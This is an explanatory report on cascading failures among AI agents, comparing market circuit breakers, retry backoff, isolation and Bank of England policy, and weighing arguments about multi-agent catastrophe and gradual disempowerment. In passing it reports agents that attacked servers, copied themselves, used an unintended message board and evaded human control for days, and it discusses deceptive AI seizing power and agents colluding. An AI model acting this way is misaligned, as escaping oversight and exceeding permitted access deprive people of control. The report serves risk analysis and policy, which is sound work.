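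The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* has four priorities. The first is to build realistic, reproducible testbeds, such as virtual marketplaces and workflows that span several organisations. The others are to study how networks of agents fail, to secure identity and reputation systems, and to develop methods for monitoring agents in use and limiting the harm they cause together. The largest grants are $1 million over one or two years, so the fund could pay for about ten projects of that size. The organisers planned to choose the recipients in autumn 2026.

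Better testbeds will also need better records of real agents to check them against. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market.

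## Ways to slow or stop a cascade

Simulations will not reveal every dangerous combination of agents, so markets and computer networks also need safeguards that act during a cascade. A safeguard can halt the activity, slow it down, lower the loop gain, cut the links between agents, or make the agents less alike. Exchanges and cloud companies have used some of these safeguards for decades, but there is much less evidence of how well they work on AI agents.

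### Halting: circuit breakers and price bands

American exchanges adopted a market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rule, described in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The breaker stopped trading only once before 2020, then four times in ten days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

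Individual shares have had price bands since 2013, under a system called limit up–limit down (LULD). For most large companies, the band extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $25, nobody may trade below $23.75 or above $26.25. When the best offer to sell drops to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to accept or withdraw the orders at that price. If they don't, trading in the share stops everywhere for at least five minutes. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 of these 15-second warnings, about 11% of which led to a halt.

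The bands had their first market-wide test on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened after steep falls abroad. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) report, reports 1,278 halts that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. More than 80% were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares and trade like a single one. On the exchange that lists most of these funds, 79 securities halted at least five times each.

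Over 60% of the halts stopped prices from rising. The bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading, so prices that fell in large steps then had to recover in smaller ones. Suppose a fund fell 10% twice, from $100 to $90 and then to $81. With a 5% band, it could climb only to $85.05 before the next halt, then to $89.30, $93.77 and $98.46. Four halts totaling at least 20 minutes would delay its return to $100. The bands no longer double at the opening.

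Market makers told the NYSE that they had wanted to buy more. Some feared that a market-wide halt would trap them with the shares they had bought, and others could not value a fund while trading in its shares was halted. Market makers have an interest in looser rules, but the trading records also show that they pulled back. For SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was almost 80% below July's average.

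On August 24, 2015, a rule designed for trouble in one security paused trading in hundreds of related ones. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the exchange-traded funds that followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to halt as those that followed it least.

The market-wide breaker did not trigger. SPY fell by as much as 7.8%, but the official index fell by only 5.2%, according to the SEC summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened on the NYSE, which probably explains the difference.

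### Do halts calm traders or hurry them?

A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it starts. If many do so, they bring the halt closer, which economists call the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who dislike being unable to sell during a halt. As the price nears the threshold, it has to fall further to attract buyers willing to take that risk. The paper also reports the predicted rise in volatility and trading in E-mini records from 2013 to 2020. Falling markets are usually volatile anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise the circuit breaker caused.

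China's experience is consistent with the model. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with a threshold of only 5%. The breaker triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities abolished it.

Short halts in single shares may work differently. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 brief interruptions on two European markets and found that trading slowed as an interruption approached, perhaps because traders have less to fear from being locked in for a few minutes than for the rest of the day.

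Trading halts seem to correct prices better than they calm traders. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) found that American pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but did not calm the market afterwards. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017) found that prices tended to return to their earlier range after a pause, which suggests that a brief shortage of orders triggers many pauses. But exchanges cancelled no fewer trades under the limit up-limit down price bands than under the simpler breakers they replaced.

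Most of the evidence on AI agents comes from incidents. When many of the OpenAI agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at once in July 2026, others carried on, and later agents reused material that earlier ones had left behind. Stopping agents therefore does not end a cascade if other agents can restart it from the files left behind. Stopping them also interrupts their useful work, which does more harm the more people depend on them.

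### Slowing: speed bumps and batch auctions

The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds so that it can update orders whose prices follow the wider market before a faster trader exploits an outdated price. The delay is far too short for people to intervene, and it does not lower the loop gain, because each reaction arrives later but is just as large.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed a larger change. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Under their proposal, an exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then hold an auction in which everyone trades at the same price.

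Speed is profitable in today's markets because a fast firm can accept an outdated offer before it is cancelled. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at $10.01, and news then raises its value to $10.10. The market maker rushes to cancel the offer while ten other firms rush to accept it. If all 11 are equally fast, the market maker has a 1 in 11 chance of winning the race, and otherwise it loses 9 cents a share. It protects itself by offering fewer shares at worse prices, which reduces the market's liquidity.

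Holding an auction every 100 milliseconds makes this race much less important. A firm that is 0.1 milliseconds faster than the market maker gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds before an auction, which happens 0.1% of the time. Even then, the ten firms have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $10.10, so the market maker loses little or nothing.

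In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would increase liquidity and make very short crashes less likely, a prediction based on their model of the market. Batching would do less to relieve a shortage of buyers that lasts for minutes, as in May 2010. It also makes every trader wait, including those who are not racing to trade first.

Batching could suit AI agents that shop for people. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received. If the marketplace collected offers for a minute and delivered them together, businesses would gain nothing by replying first. The agents might still favour the offer at the top of the list, so the marketplace would also have to shuffle the offers.

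### Lowering the gain: back-off, budgets and rate limits

Programs that retry failed requests can keep an overloaded server from recovering. A common remedy is exponential back-off, in which a program doubles its waiting time after each failure. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns that back-off alone is not enough, because programs that failed together will wait equally long and retry at the same time. Adding jitter, a random variation in the waiting time, spreads out the retries.

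Suppose 1,000 clients lose contact with a server at the same moment. The server can answer 100 requests a second, and if more than 100 arrive in a second, all of them time out. Without jitter, every client waits exactly 1 second before retrying, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds before later retries. Jitter makes each client retry at a random moment within a window of that length. For simplicity, assume all clients begin each window together.

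| Attempt | Length of wait or window | Retries in the busiest second, without jitter | Average retries per second, with jitter | Result with jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 1,000 | 1,000 | all time out |
| 2 | 2 seconds | 1,000 | 500 | all time out |
| 3 | 4 seconds | 1,000 | 250 | all time out |
| 4 | 8 seconds | 1,000 | 125 | nearly all time out |
| 5 | 16 seconds | 1,000 | 63 | all succeed |

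With jitter, all the clients succeed within about half a minute, whereas without it they never get an answer, however long they wait. The window has to be longer than 1,000/100, or 10 seconds, but the clients have no way to tell how many others are waiting. Doubling the window lets them reach a long enough one without that information.

Exponential backoff with jitter is one of the most widely used remedies in computing. In a 2023 update to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, AWS reported that most of its software development kits now include both features. The main drawback is delay, since a client may wait many seconds after the server has recovered. Waiting is also pointless if the error is permanent. In such cases, AWS's *Retry with backoff pattern* recommends a software circuit breaker, which stops a program from sending requests to a failing service.

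A retry budget limits retries to a fixed share of a program's requests, such as 10%. In the earlier example of a server that could handle 1,000 requests a second, three retries per request made any normal load above 250 vulnerable to permanent overload. With a 10% budget, the total load is at most 1.1 times the normal load, so only normal loads above about 909 (1,000/1.1) are vulnerable. But some requests fail that another retry would have saved.

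A rate limit caps how much an agent can do in a given time. In the earlier example of ten agents that each reply to every message from the others, a limit of one message per agent per minute would hold the total to ten a minute. Each message would still prompt nine replies until the agents reached the limit, so the channel would fill with chatter and useful messages would also have to wait.

AI agents need such limits. In one run of Anthropic's shared-queue experiment, almost all of the agents' requests failed, though the run did not measure how well back-off would have solved the problem. Limits are more dependable when the server enforces them, because an agent can misread an instruction to slow down or decide that its task is an exception.

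### Cutting links: isolation, quarantine and limits on distance

Isolation prevents agents from affecting one another or the computers around them. The best evidence that it works for AI agents is that OpenClaw's optional sandbox blocked the self-copying attack described earlier. Users seem to leave the sandbox off, perhaps because isolation removes much of what makes a personal agent useful. Isolation must also block every route, including unintended ones like the message board that OpenAI's agents found in July.

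Quarantine removes an agent after it shows signs of trouble. In the earlier contagion example, where each infected agent infected two others over four days, isolating each one in under two days would stop the growth. The July attack moved much faster, drawing in most of the active agents within a day. Quarantine also takes healthy agents out of service when the detector wrongly flags them, as the health checks did during the AWS outage.

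A limit on distance restricts how many times in a row agents can pass on a message or delegate a task. If each agent can delegate to three others, a limit of two steps allows at most 3 + 9 = 12 more agents to become involved, and a limit of five steps allows at most 363. Data packets on the internet have a similar limit, set by a counter in each packet. Each router lowers the counter by one and discards the packet if it reaches zero.

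Such a counter is harder to maintain for language model agents, because an agent can read one message and put the same idea into a new one. The count then starts again unless software outside the agent links the two messages. A strict limit also prevents useful delegation, such as a specialist agent asking another specialist for help.

Cutting only some links can make a cascade more likely. In Watts's model, reducing the average number of contacts from six to three raised the gain from below 1 to almost 2, because each remaining contact had more influence. In ordinary contagion, however, fewer contacts mean fewer infections.

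OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives cascading failures a separate entry in its list of the ten main risks of AI agents. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe this risk, numbered ASI08, as false signals passing through automated systems with growing effects. Their announcement names real incidents for six of the other nine risks but none for this one, which is consistent with how few runaway loops among AI agents researchers have documented.

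PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* recommends isolation, permissions that expire after each task, and a circuit breaker between the program that plans actions and the one that carries them out. The breaker could stop execution when a plan suddenly calls for a thousand deletions. PointGuard sells safeguards of this kind, so its recommendations are limited evidence that they work.

### Making agents differ

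Jitter works by making identical programs act at different times. Other differences can help too, such as the private numbers that let agents spread themselves across two servers, or the varied safety settings that made sell-offs less severe in Kohli's simulation. Giving one agent a different role, such as safety lead, can also make someone check the whole system. These remedies have little downside unless agents have to use a worse model or make worse decisions to differ.

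### When a safeguard spreads the trouble

When one market halts trading, people who still want to sell may go to another. Suppose two markets can each absorb 100 sell orders a minute, and each receives 80. If one halts and half of its orders move to the other, the second market receives 120 and may have to halt as well. It stays within its limit only if no more than a quarter of the orders move.

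Something like this happened to individual shares in May 2010, but not to the E-mini during its five-second pause, because the E-mini traded on only one platform. The Federal Register's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of the Fifteenth Amendment* (2017) describes a later change to the price bands, under which a halt in a share continues until its main exchange has reopened trading.

Halts can also disrupt markets in related products. An option is the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price, and traders value it partly from the asset's current price. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) found that options on funds that had halted went longer without firm prices than options on other funds, even after excluding the halts themselves. The halts may have caused some of this, but the funds that halted were also the ones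 in most trouble.

Safeguards such as market-wide halts and price limits on individual shares can interfere with each other. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that reached their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of triggering a market-wide halt.

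Repairs have side effects too. Many of the halts in August 2015 seem to have occurred because exchanges set the first price bands from unrealistic opening quotes. From July 2016 they instead used the previous day's closing price for securities with no opening trade. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) found that these securities then halted less often but more often entered long "straddle states". In a straddle state, the best price on one side of the market lies outside the band, so nobody can trade at it, but the security does not halt, which makes the interruption less obvious.

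If one AI supplier limits requests, agents may switch to another and overload it, just as sellers move to other markets when one halts trading. Exchanges prevent some of this by halting trading in a share everywhere at once. Competing AI suppliers could coordinate similarly, but they would have to agree beforehand on when to act and which agents' work should continue.

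## The Bank of England and the regulation of systemic risk from agents

AI suppliers would need someone to coordinate them if they were to limit requests together, and each gains little by paying for a safeguard that mainly protects others. Finance has regulators for this kind of problem. Microprudential regulators check whether each firm could survive a shock, while macroprudential regulators supervise the system as a whole, including how firms' reactions to a shock affect one another. Britain's macroprudential regulator is the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), set up after the 2008 financial crisis. Its main task, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), is to identify, monitor and reduce systemic risks.

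### When a safe rule becomes dangerous

Suppose a rule forbids investment firms to hold assets worth more than ten times their capital. A firm with £10 billion of capital and £100 billion of assets is at the limit. If asset prices fall by 1%, the firm has £99 billion of assets and £9 billion of capital, so it must sell £9 billion of assets to comply. The sale protects the firm and the people who lent to it.

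Now suppose that every £100 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.4%, and that several identical firms follow the rule.

| Firms | Forced sales after a 1% fall | Further fall from those sales | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £9 billion | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 10 | £90 billion | 0.36% | 1.6% |
| 20 | £180 billion | 0.72% | 3.6% |
| 30 | £270 billion | 1.08% | keeps growing |

With 30 firms the loop gain is above 1, even though an inspector checking each firm separately would find it obeying a prudent rule. A macroprudential regulator can relax the rule for all the firms at once. If it raised the limit to 11 times capital after the first fall, no firm would have to sell.

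The FPC similarly makes banks build up extra capital in normal times and lets them use it in a crisis, as it did after the Brexit referendum and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, gives a recent example of forced selling. In South Korea, exchange-traded funds that invest with borrowed money adjusted their holdings as share prices fell, which can deepen a fall. AI agents could produce the same effect without any official rule if their owners all chose similar safety settings.

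### From a thought experiment to a dispute with Parliament

In May 2024 Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), described the danger from learning programs, speaking for himself and not for the Bank. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) imagines two trading programs, Val and Flo. Val looks for assets whose price differs from their true value. If it does this better than people, investors move their money to programs like it, and human traders leave the market. Prices become more accurate, but the market loses the variety that helped it absorb surprises. Hall had seen something similar as a young trader in the 1990s, when funds and banks rushed to hire mathematicians and the hedge fund LTCM was the model of success. LTCM almost collapsed after the Russian crisis of 1998, and the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue.

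Flo predicts what other traders will do. It might learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and start making shocks worse, as the learning programs in Dou's later simulations did when they created price bubbles.

Hall accepted that new programs might make markets more varied at first. He expected the variety to shrink later, once firms had settled on the best design and nobody had a financial reason to back another. If he is right, a regulator who measures similarity in the early years will get a reassuring result that later stops being true.

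In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The committee's inquiry received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). On 20 January 2026 the committee accused the regulators of a "wait and see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests, as BusinessWorld reported in *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*.

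Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in a letter of 1 April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), she agreed that stress tests were valuable, but her commitments were narrower than the MPs' request:

- The Bank would develop scenarios of how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets, and use them to inform its stress tests, including system-wide exercises.
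- It would add AI scenarios to tests of how firms cope with cyber attacks and other disruptions.
- It would simulate trading agents to look for herding, which became Project Logos.

In a system-wide exercise, firms report how they would respond to a shock, learn how the others responded, and respond again. An AI scenario for such an exercise could be a collapse in AI companies' share prices, with people making all the decisions. The letter contains no promise of an exercise in which firms' own agents react to one another.

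The MPs also wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud companies under direct oversight by the end of 2026. Regulators had published the final rules for supervising critical suppliers in November 2024, but 17 months later the Treasury had not named any companies.

### Kill switches and collective behaviour

In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at a central bankers' conference in Portugal on 30 June, Breeden said that the Bank's rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically approve everything agents do. She asked whether markets need a kill switch that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash, and whether agents' goals could include the public interest.

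Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential shift, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. The speech changed no rules, however, and Breeden presented both ideas as subjects for research.

On 12 November, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported a further warning from Hall that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank of England raised multi-agent dynamics as a concern in its Financial Stability Report. According to the FPC's record of its November meeting, agents could destabilise the system together even if each did what its owner intended, including when they belonged to different firms.

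The Financial Policy Committee gives the example of customers' agents all moving deposits in response to the same news. Suppose a bank holds enough cash to repay 20% of its deposits. It has 20 days to find more cash or seek help if customers withdraw 1% of the original deposits each day, but only two days if their agents withdraw 10% a day.

The table shows how far each measure had progressed by the end of November 2026.

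| Decided or in operation | Planned or under way | Only discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of critical suppliers, with five more named on 17 November | AI scenarios for stress tests and cyber tests | A market-wide kill switch for AI trading |
| Reporting of important suppliers from 18 March 2027 | Project Logos' report on herding | Public-interest goals built into agents |
| A forum where important financial firms share experience of advanced AI | A Systemic Resilience Council of Bank officials and senior industry figures | Arrangements for one bank to run another's basic services |
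| | New expectations on cyber resilience, open for consultation | New rules on who answers for an agent's actions |

The firmest measures deal with suppliers and outages. The Bank is researching the risk from agents that work normally but react alike, and has said that the authorities will need to assess whether system-level safeguards against this risk are adequate.

### What the same tools would mean outside finance

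Stress tests would be useful wherever many organisations have the same emergency plan. Suppose three AI suppliers handle 50%, 30% and 20% of the work that agents do for a country's hospitals, and each could take on a quarter more than it does now. Every hospital plans to switch supplier in an outage. If the largest supplier fails, the other two can absorb only 12.5 of its 50 percentage points, leaving three-quarters of its work without a supplier. Each hospital's plan would still pass if it were tested alone, because the shortage arises only when many hospitals switch at once.

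Hall wanted stress tests to show how programs react, as well as whether firms survive. He suggested searching for conditions that make a program behave badly, and repeating the tests because programs keep learning. He also wanted testers to check whether a program has learned to follow the rules or only to avoid being caught breaking them. These proposals would apply equally to agents that buy electricity or book freight.

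Concentration limits cap how much of a system depends on one thing. The Bank has studied concentration among AI suppliers without proposing a limit, but it uses a similar limit for mortgages. Regulators aim to keep loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of new mortgages overall, but individual lenders may exceed that share. An equivalent for agents would cap the share of an industry's work that runs on one model and leave each company free to choose. If a model reached the cap, someone would have to decide which companies could use it.

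A cap would also help with only some failures. In Kohli's simulation of AI-managed savings, having more suppliers did not soften sell-offs caused by similar safety rules.

The regime for critical suppliers covers companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury chooses the companies, and the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave towards customers and in markets, supervise the services these companies provide. The regime aims to manage the risks from failure or disruption, and recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft have shown why that matters. A model that leads thousands of agents to the same wrong decision while working normally is a different problem. The FPC judged that the regime would only partly address some of the risks of advanced AI.

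An AI company may supply hospitals, ports and supermarkets as well as banks, but the regime exists to protect the financial system. Supervisors could require better recovery plans for a service that banks use, and hospitals using the same service might also benefit. To protect hospitals deliberately, a government would need similar powers for other essential services.

Reporting shared dependencies is probably the easiest tool for other industries to copy. From March 2027, British financial firms will have to tell regulators which outside suppliers they rely on most, so that regulators can spot a company whose failure would hit many firms at once. Three delivery companies, for example, might buy agents from three software firms without knowing that all the agents run on the same model. None of the companies could discover this from its own contracts, but an authority with all three reports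 could if the reports named the suppliers' own suppliers.

The FPC also wants agents to be traceable, so that investigators can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. Traceability would also help outside finance, wherever agents with different owners interact.

Powers to halt activity work only if there is a point at which to apply them. An exchange can stop trading because every order passes through its computers. Adrian (2026) warned that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets. Most agents outside finance have no equivalent of an exchange. A supplier can cut off agents that call a model on its own servers, but not agents that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

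Halting agents also requires a plan for the work that must continue. Breeden cited Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, in which some banks can provide basic services when others cannot. The Bank is now working with industry to identify the minimum payments and financial market activity that must continue after a severe disruption. Hospitals would need a similar list of essential work before anyone could safely switch off their agents.

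### International standards and the Australian report

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which governments created after the 2008 crisis, coordinates financial regulation between countries. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, chairs it. The FSB published reports on AI in 2017, 2024 and 2025, and in June 2026 it began consulting on good practice for financial firms. The consultation resulted in 12 practices covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

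These practices mainly cover how an institution should manage its own AI. They should make individual failures less common, but 30 firms could follow all 12 and still sell at the same time. The FSB also cannot pass laws, so its standards take effect only when national authorities adopt them.

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues wrote a broader analysis for the Australian government. It covers multi-agent systems in companies generally, including the encounters between different owners' agents described earlier, which are outside a financial regulator's responsibilities unless they affect financial firms. But it only analyses risks and controls, and gives no authority the power to supervise the agents. The FSB's members have such powers over finance, but the FSB's 12 practices concentrate on the individual firm.

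### Is it too early to regulate?

Traders told Risk.net in November 2026 that autonomous trading was still far off. A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October supports them. Business Quarter reports that, of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

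This is a good reason not to impose detailed trading rules now, but a weaker reason to delay reporting and testing, because the long wait for the first critical suppliers to be designated shows how slowly new powers come into use. The survey also counts firms, so it cannot show how much money the agents control. It doesn't rule out the danger from customers' agents either, which could withdraw deposits in a rush even if no traders were autonomous. Companies abroad have begun launching such agents, and some banks have already restricted their access to accounts.

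Missing data is a more serious problem. Goldstein noted that researchers do not know which trading firms use which algorithms. The new supplier reports will provide only some of the missing information. They do not include the settings of agents' safety rules, so regulators with complete reports could still miss similarities in those settings, which mattered most in Kohli's simulated sell-offs. It might be more useful to ask firms what price falls or losses would make their agents sell, although firms would worry about rivals learning the answers.

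Requiring firms to use different models may push some of them towards worse ones, and Hall's argument suggests that firms will not maintain variety voluntarily if it costs them money. But the best combination of remedies in Kohli's simulation had no measurable cost, and it changed when and how much agents traded without changing which models they used. Regulators could therefore start by requiring agents to act at different times, while letting firms choose their own models.

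The hardest objection to answer is that no authority covers all sectors and countries. In August 2026 Bailey told the G20 group of large economies that the risks of advanced AI "will not respect national borders", according to *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026). A British regulator can require a British bank to prepare for the failure of a foreign model, but it may have little say over how the developer tests the model or when the developer replaces it. In June the G7 group of rich democracies had asked its finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's risks further, including those to finance. Even if they agreed on common rules for banks, those rules would not cover a cascade that began among agents in hospitals or software companies and later reached the banks.

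## How much interactions between agents add to the risk of catastrophe

A cascade that crosses from one industry to another could do enormous damage, but people can usually repair the damage afterwards. A catastrophe here means a global disaster that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over society. The question is how much likelier such a disaster becomes because agents affect one another:

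added risk = P(catastrophe if agents interact) − P(catastrophe if the same agents act in isolation)

In isolation, the agents are just as numerous and have the same abilities and instructions, but nothing one agent does changes what another observes. Isolated agents can still do great harm, for instance by replacing workers or helping someone build a weapon. Interactions could also reduce the risk, because agents may catch one another's mistakes.

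Suppose agents acting alone cause a catastrophe with probability a, and if they don't, interactions between agents cause one with probability b. Interactions then add (1 − a) × b to the risk. If b is 20%, they add 18 percentage points when a is 10%, but only 2 when a is 90%. Someone who expects a single AI system to destroy humanity should therefore think interactions add little risk, even if she believes they are very dangerous.

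### Arguments that interaction adds a lot

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which companies automate their management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and energy, until together they can operate without people. They sell goods so cheaply that nobody can show in court that they do harm, and they make deals too quickly for regulators to follow. By the time people realise that the companies' goals do not include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

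Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and both versions end the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one member wanders off. He concludes that correcting or shutting down particular AI systems would not be enough, and that societies must also reduce the competitive pressure. The retellings clarify the idea but are not independent evidence for it, because Critch chose the ending each time.

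*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't. Losses of influence also spread from one system to another. A company that profits from AI can lobby for rules that favour AI, and a government that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to voters. The paper concludes that people could permanently lose the power to shape their future, and perhaps to feed themselves, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

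This argument depends on the loop gain, the factor by which a loss is multiplied on each pass around the loop. Suppose that a 10% loss of economic influence causes people to lose 8% of their political influence, and a 10% loss of political influence causes an 8% loss of economic influence. The gain is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the total loss is about 2.8 times the initial one. If each 10% loss caused an 11% loss instead, the gain would be 1.21 and the losses would keep growing. Kulveit and colleagues leave the location of such tipping points to future research.

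Interactions between agents add only part of this danger, since AI could replace workers even if every agent dealt only with people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk. But in the path it describes, people lose their jobs to AI and can't afford basic needs, which does not require agents to influence one another. Interaction matters more in Critch's story, where automated companies become each other's customers and no longer need human ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to respond.

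Hammond and colleagues make a broader and more cautious argument. Their premises are that advanced agents will increasingly interact, and that interaction creates problems which studies of single systems miss. They identify seven sources of risk:

- agents that know different things
- networks that spread small changes widely
- competition that rewards harmful behaviour
- unstable feedback
- difficulty in making trustworthy commitments
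- groups that act as if they had goals of their own
- security weaknesses that exist only when agents are connected

They conclude that these risks need attention of their own. Some of their evidence comes from harms that are far from catastrophic, such as pricing algorithms that kept petrol expensive in Germany. This evidence shows that interaction causes harm, but not that the harm would become irreversible.

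Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a fourth combine the results. They reason that individual agents have uneven skills, that specialists are often cheaper than one very capable model, and that common communication standards let agents find and hire one another. They conclude that a network could become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, because safety tests examine individual agents.

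The paper described most models as unable to handle software tasks longer than about three hours, but individual agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single system may therefore reach general intelligence before a network does. The argument about cost still holds, because companies have reason to use cheap specialists even when a more capable model exists.

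### Arguments that interaction adds little

Interactions between agents might add little to the risk because a single system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues cite Carlsmith (2023) and Ngo and colleagues (2022) for the scenario in which a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, deceives people and then suddenly seizes power. These works support a high value of a but do not show that b is low, so someone can accept the scenario and still worry about interactions if the first powerful systems turn out to be safe.

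Critch's story also drew the objection that its companies' AI systems must already be misaligned in the ordinary sense. An AI manager that served its company's shareholders would warn them that they were about to run out of oxygen. Governments with equally good advisers would learn of the danger too, and have strong reasons to agree on limits that keep their own citizens alive. On this view, the catastrophe comes from a failure to align individual systems, and the interaction between them only determines how it unfolds.

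The disagreement depends partly on how much it costs a company to look after people. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of its income it reinvests, and a ruthless rival reinvests everything. The table compares the two companies when the rival has grown 10,000-fold.

| Share of income spent on looking after people | Company's growth | Size relative to the rival |
|---|---|---|
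| 5% | 6,310-fold | 63% |
| 20% | 1,585-fold | 16% |
| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |

If looking after people costs companies 5%, those that do it remain large, and a modest tax on their rivals could close the gap. If it costs 50%, they become irrelevant unless governments intervene early. Food and housing might cost a very rich economy little, but keeping people in charge could cost far more if each decision has to wait for someone to understand it. In Critch's story, this delay puts less automated companies at a disadvantage.

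Bariach and Law accept that safer individual agents generally make the population safer. They doubt this is enough, because some agents will always be badly aligned or deliberately harmful, and careful agents may lose out to them. They propose changing the rules and incentives under which agents interact. If that works, aligned agents could coordinate to prevent a disaster, but only after someone has built the institutions they need.

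Interactions between agents might make AI safer. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be easier to govern than one powerful system, because overseers can watch and restrict messages and payments more easily than they can interpret a model's internal workings. This advantage exists only if the agents use channels that somebody monitors.

Past cascades also suggest that interactions between agents add little to the risk of catastrophe, because most were brief and people could reverse them. In May 2010, for example, share prices recovered within half an hour. But even if 100 large cascades had occurred without a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe per cascade could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The record of past cascades is also biased, since nobody would be left to study one that had killed everyone. And in the past, people outside the failing system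 could step in to repair it, which would be harder if agents ran most of the economy.

### What would turn a cascade into a catastrophe

For a cascade to become irreversible, the agents would need control over something essential, such as weapons, food or electricity. People would also have to be unable to intervene in time, the safeguards would have to fail together, and there would have to be no way to recover afterwards.

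| Condition | Cascades so far | "Flash war" | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of critical systems | limited | weapons | most of the economy and government |
| People cannot intervene | for seconds or hours | the war moves too fast | people cannot agree to stop |
| Safeguards fail together | sometimes | officials and machines rely on the same false alarm | companies, states and culture weaken one another |
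| No way back | no | yes, if enough people die | yes, if people lose all their influence |

OpenAI's agents evaded human control for days in July 2026, but the servers they broke into did not run anything essential to survival.

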